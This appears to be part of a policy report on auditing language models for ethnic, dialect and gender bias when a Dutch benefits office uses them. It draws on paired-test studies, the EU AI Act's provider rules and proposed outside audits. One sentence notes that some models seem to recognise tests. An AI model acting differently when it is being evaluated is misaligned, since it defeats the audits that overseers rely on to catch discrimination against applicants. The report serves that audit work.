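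Dialect can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with versions in standard German. In one task, ten models matched the two writers to jobs such as psychiatrist and farmworker. The researchers scored the choices from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no bias and 1 meant that the dialect writer always got the job requiring less education. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, equivalent to about 96 stereotypical choices in 100.

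Spelling mistakes do not seem to explain this result. In a related word-association task, the models showed a stronger bias on most traits against dialect than against standard German that the researchers had randomly garbled. But in the job task, the models had to choose between two people with almost no other information about them. The score is good evidence that the models associate dialect with low education, but it probably overstates how much dialect would matter in a full benefits file.

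### What paired tests have found

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers fictitious applications under different names. When only the name changes, the differences in recent language models' answers are mostly small, and their direction depends on the model and the question.

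Hiring bias can differ between model versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest hiring test, compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for entry-level American jobs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, while the much larger Llama 3.3 showed no clear difference. An office that switches to a newer or cheaper model could therefore change which group it disadvantages, and it can infer little about the new version from its approval of the old one.

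*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) came closest to testing decisions about benefits. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical costs or education and gave them to 14 models under names associated with different ethnic groups. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names. When the models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names came 0.067 places lower. Both effects are tiny, but they point in opposite directions.

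Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the names, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average gap between white and other names was $36. When the stories differed too, with names balanced across them, the gap rose to $121. These averages ignore which group gained, so random differences that might otherwise cancel out add up instead, and part of the increase may be noise.

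The stated cause of a person's need mattered much more. People who lost their income through outside events received on average $469 more than people whose own choices had caused the problem. The second group received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. If a benefit depends only on income and childcare hours, a note about a parent's drinking should not affect who gets checked. A paired test should therefore vary legally irrelevant facts as well as signs of origin.

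Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference by race after they corrected for the number of tests. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had found, but the lending and triage data were not.

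A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any group difference, and the first candidate gained about 0.11 places. This could lead to discrimination if an office submits files in batches sorted by surname, because common initials differ between communities. Submitting files one at a time would avoid the problem.

A badly phrased question can also make a model look biased. When Chen and Xiao did not let their models rate two CVs as equally good, candidates from one group seemed to be selected 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. The difference disappeared when the models could declare a tie. An auditor therefore has to ask the model the same question the office will ask, with the same possible answers.

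These studies do not support a general claim that current language models discriminate by name. They also do not show that any particular use is free of bias, partly because a name is a weak signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that one model, OLMo-2, treated the user as white for almost all indirect cues. A name test on that model could find no bias only because the model failed to detect the cue. Asking a model directly about bias is no more reliable. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), an earlier study of immigration choices, found that ChatGPT models answered that gender should not influence decisions, yet slightly favoured women when they had to choose.

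### A benefits office that asks a language model whom to check

Suppose an office gives a language model each applicant's letters, invoices and call notes, and asks it for a half-page summary and a suggestion on whether to check the application. Many of the tests proposed for the 2013 model would still work.

| Test | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, legal basis and consequences of a check | Nothing | The office |
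| Selection ratios on last year's files | Nothing, if the prompt and model version stay fixed | The office |
| Accuracy of suggestions, compared with random checks | Nothing | The office |
| Accuracy of summaries | Staff compare a sample with the full files | The office |
| Effect of names, dialect and other signs of origin | Repeated paired prompts replace the removal of inputs | The office or integrator |
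| Training data and the source of a bias | An outsider cannot trace either from the answers | The developer |
| Effects of an update | The office can usually test only after release | The developer first, then the office |

For the paired test, auditors could take 1,000 past files and make two versions of each, one with a common Dutch name and one with a common Moroccan name. In this invented result, the suggestion stays the same for 960 files and changes for 40:

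| | Moroccan name: check | Moroccan name: no check |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch name: check | 60 | 10 |
| Dutch name: no check | 30 | 900 |

The model flags 7 per cent of applicants for checks when they are given a Dutch name and 9 per cent of the same applicants when they are given a Moroccan one. The result changes with the name for 40 applicants, of whom 30 are flagged only under the Moroccan name and 10 only under the Dutch one. If names made no difference, these changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 450. In an office with 70,000 applicants of foreign descent, a similar gap would mean about 1,400 extra checks.

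The auditors need to repeat each prompt, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If rerunning the Dutch versions changed the suggestion for 25 files, some of the 40 changes would be due to instability. Instability alone would not explain why three-quarters of the changes went against the Moroccan name, but it would be a fault in itself, because chance would decide whether some parents had to wait for their money.

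Most files are probably so clear-cut that changing the name would hardly affect the model's suggestion, so the auditors should include borderline ones. *MIRAGE* (2026), a set of tests for anti-Muslim bias, uses a loan application that narrowly misses two of the lender's thresholds. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which a scorecard cannot do, so the test files should look like the office's ordinary work.

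A paired test measures only the effect of the detail that changes. A similar test in Rotterdam missed most of the disadvantage that parents faced. Changing the name on a file could have no effect on a language model's selections, but the model could still select more migrants because their files contain more letters about missing documents. The office would also need to count selections by nationality among real applicants.

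Even a summary that makes no recommendation can affect who gets checked. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) created matching male and female versions of 617 real care records from a London council. Google's Gemma mentioned a man's "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" but only "subsequent health complications" for the matching woman. Gemma described people as disabled 19 times, and 18 of those people were men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Both were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would suit a benefits office well. If one parent's summary mentions that they were in hospital when a form was due and another's omits the same fact, the official may be lenient only with the first.

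*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias when models made decisions but not when they wrote summaries. Rickman's result for Gemma shows that an office cannot assume every model's summaries are unbiased, so it should read a sample of paired summaries for missing facts and differences in tone.

If the auditors find a problem, the office can rewrite the prompt, replace names with numbers or choose another model. It cannot find out which training texts caused the problem or remove them. It may also be unable to keep the version it tested. Lukk notes that suppliers offer fixed, dated versions of only some models. With an open-weight model, the office can keep its own copy and repeat the tests whenever it likes.

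### When the integrator or office becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that selects benefit applicants for checks, will have to test it. With general-purpose AI, the provider of the finished system is often not the company that developed the model.

Under the current rules, as listed on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a company or public body becomes the provider of an existing high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

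| Arrangement | Who is the provider of the high-risk system? |
|---|---|
| An integrator sells a product for selecting benefit files, and the office uses it as intended | The integrator |
| The office puts its own name on that product | The office |
| The office builds its own selection tool on a language model | The office |
| The office gives a general office assistant the job of selecting files | Probably the office |

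A system that only writes neutral summaries might be exempt from the high-risk rules because that work is preparatory. The exemption would be hard to defend once the prompt asked which people to check, because the system would then be profiling them. An employee could therefore make the office subject to a provider's duties by adding one sentence to a prompt, perhaps without the legal department knowing. An audit should record the approved prompts and limit who can change them.

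When the provider changes in this way, the original provider must cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this explicitly means it must hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier could avoid the duty with a line in its terms of use, leaving the office with a provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

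Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. It is unclear how much help this rule guarantees an office whose supplier has prohibited high-risk use.

The developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025. They must:

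- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, including any methods they used to detect bias in the data, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

The first two duties do not apply to most free and open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. None of these rules requires a developer to test how its model treats Dutch benefit applicants of different origins.

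An office that trains a model further on its own files does not necessarily take on these duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that Commission guidance of July 2025 treats an organisation that modifies a model as its provider only in certain cases. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training a large model on a few thousand benefit files would use far less. The office could still be the provider of the selection system it built with that model.

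### Audits of the models themselves

Developers publish some test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Some of these reports include bias tests, usually with general sets of questions. Outside evaluators such as the research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also examine some leading models. They focus mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks or a model acting against its operators' wishes, which have little to do with whether a surname affects a benefits check.

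A broader kind of outside audit may be coming in the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

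This would add regular outside scrutiny to an industry that has largely chosen its own tests. The control standards are still to come, so it is too early to tell how closely auditors will look at discrimination. Because the accord is voluntary, it also gives them no legal power to stop a release, which was one of the safeguards missing for the 2013 model. Even thorough auditors of a company in California will not know how a Dutch office treats a parent who has forgotten a form.

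### Auditing each use or the base model too

One reading of the Dutch precedent is that audits should concentrate on each use of a model. The ruinous debts came from the office's own rules, which testing a model alone would not have revealed. The paired tests support this reading because their results changed with the question format. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that passing an audit in one format does not certify a model for other formats an agency might use. A certificate for the base model could even do harm if an office treated it as permission to skip its own tests.

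Others want the base model audited as well, because one flaw in it can affect many offices. The benefits office reused parts of its childcare model in other selection rules, so a fault in the original could spread within one agency. A fault in a language model could spread to hundreds of municipalities, many of them too small to run thousands of paired prompts. Municipalities also have no access to the language model's training data, and the choice of training files was one of the childcare model's main weaknesses.

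American courts are considering a similar question about shared responsibility. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday to proceed. The claimants allege that Workday's screening software, which most of the largest American companies use, discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, but the court has not decided whether it did.

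The think tank CERRE (2025) takes a position between these two views. It accepts that making one party mainly responsible before launch can prevent duplicated work. But it wants everyone in the chain to be accountable after launch, when unexpected harm may come from several parties' decisions.

The Dutch cases are stronger evidence for auditing each use than for auditing the base model, since the agencies controlled their own models and most of the financial harm came from how an office treated people. The case for auditing the base model rests more on how companies now supply AI. A developer could publish how its model responds to names, dialects and scripts in several languages, and test each update before release. An office using the model could start with the weaknesses the developer had found, but it would still have to test its own prompt on its own files and track what happened to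 the people it checked.
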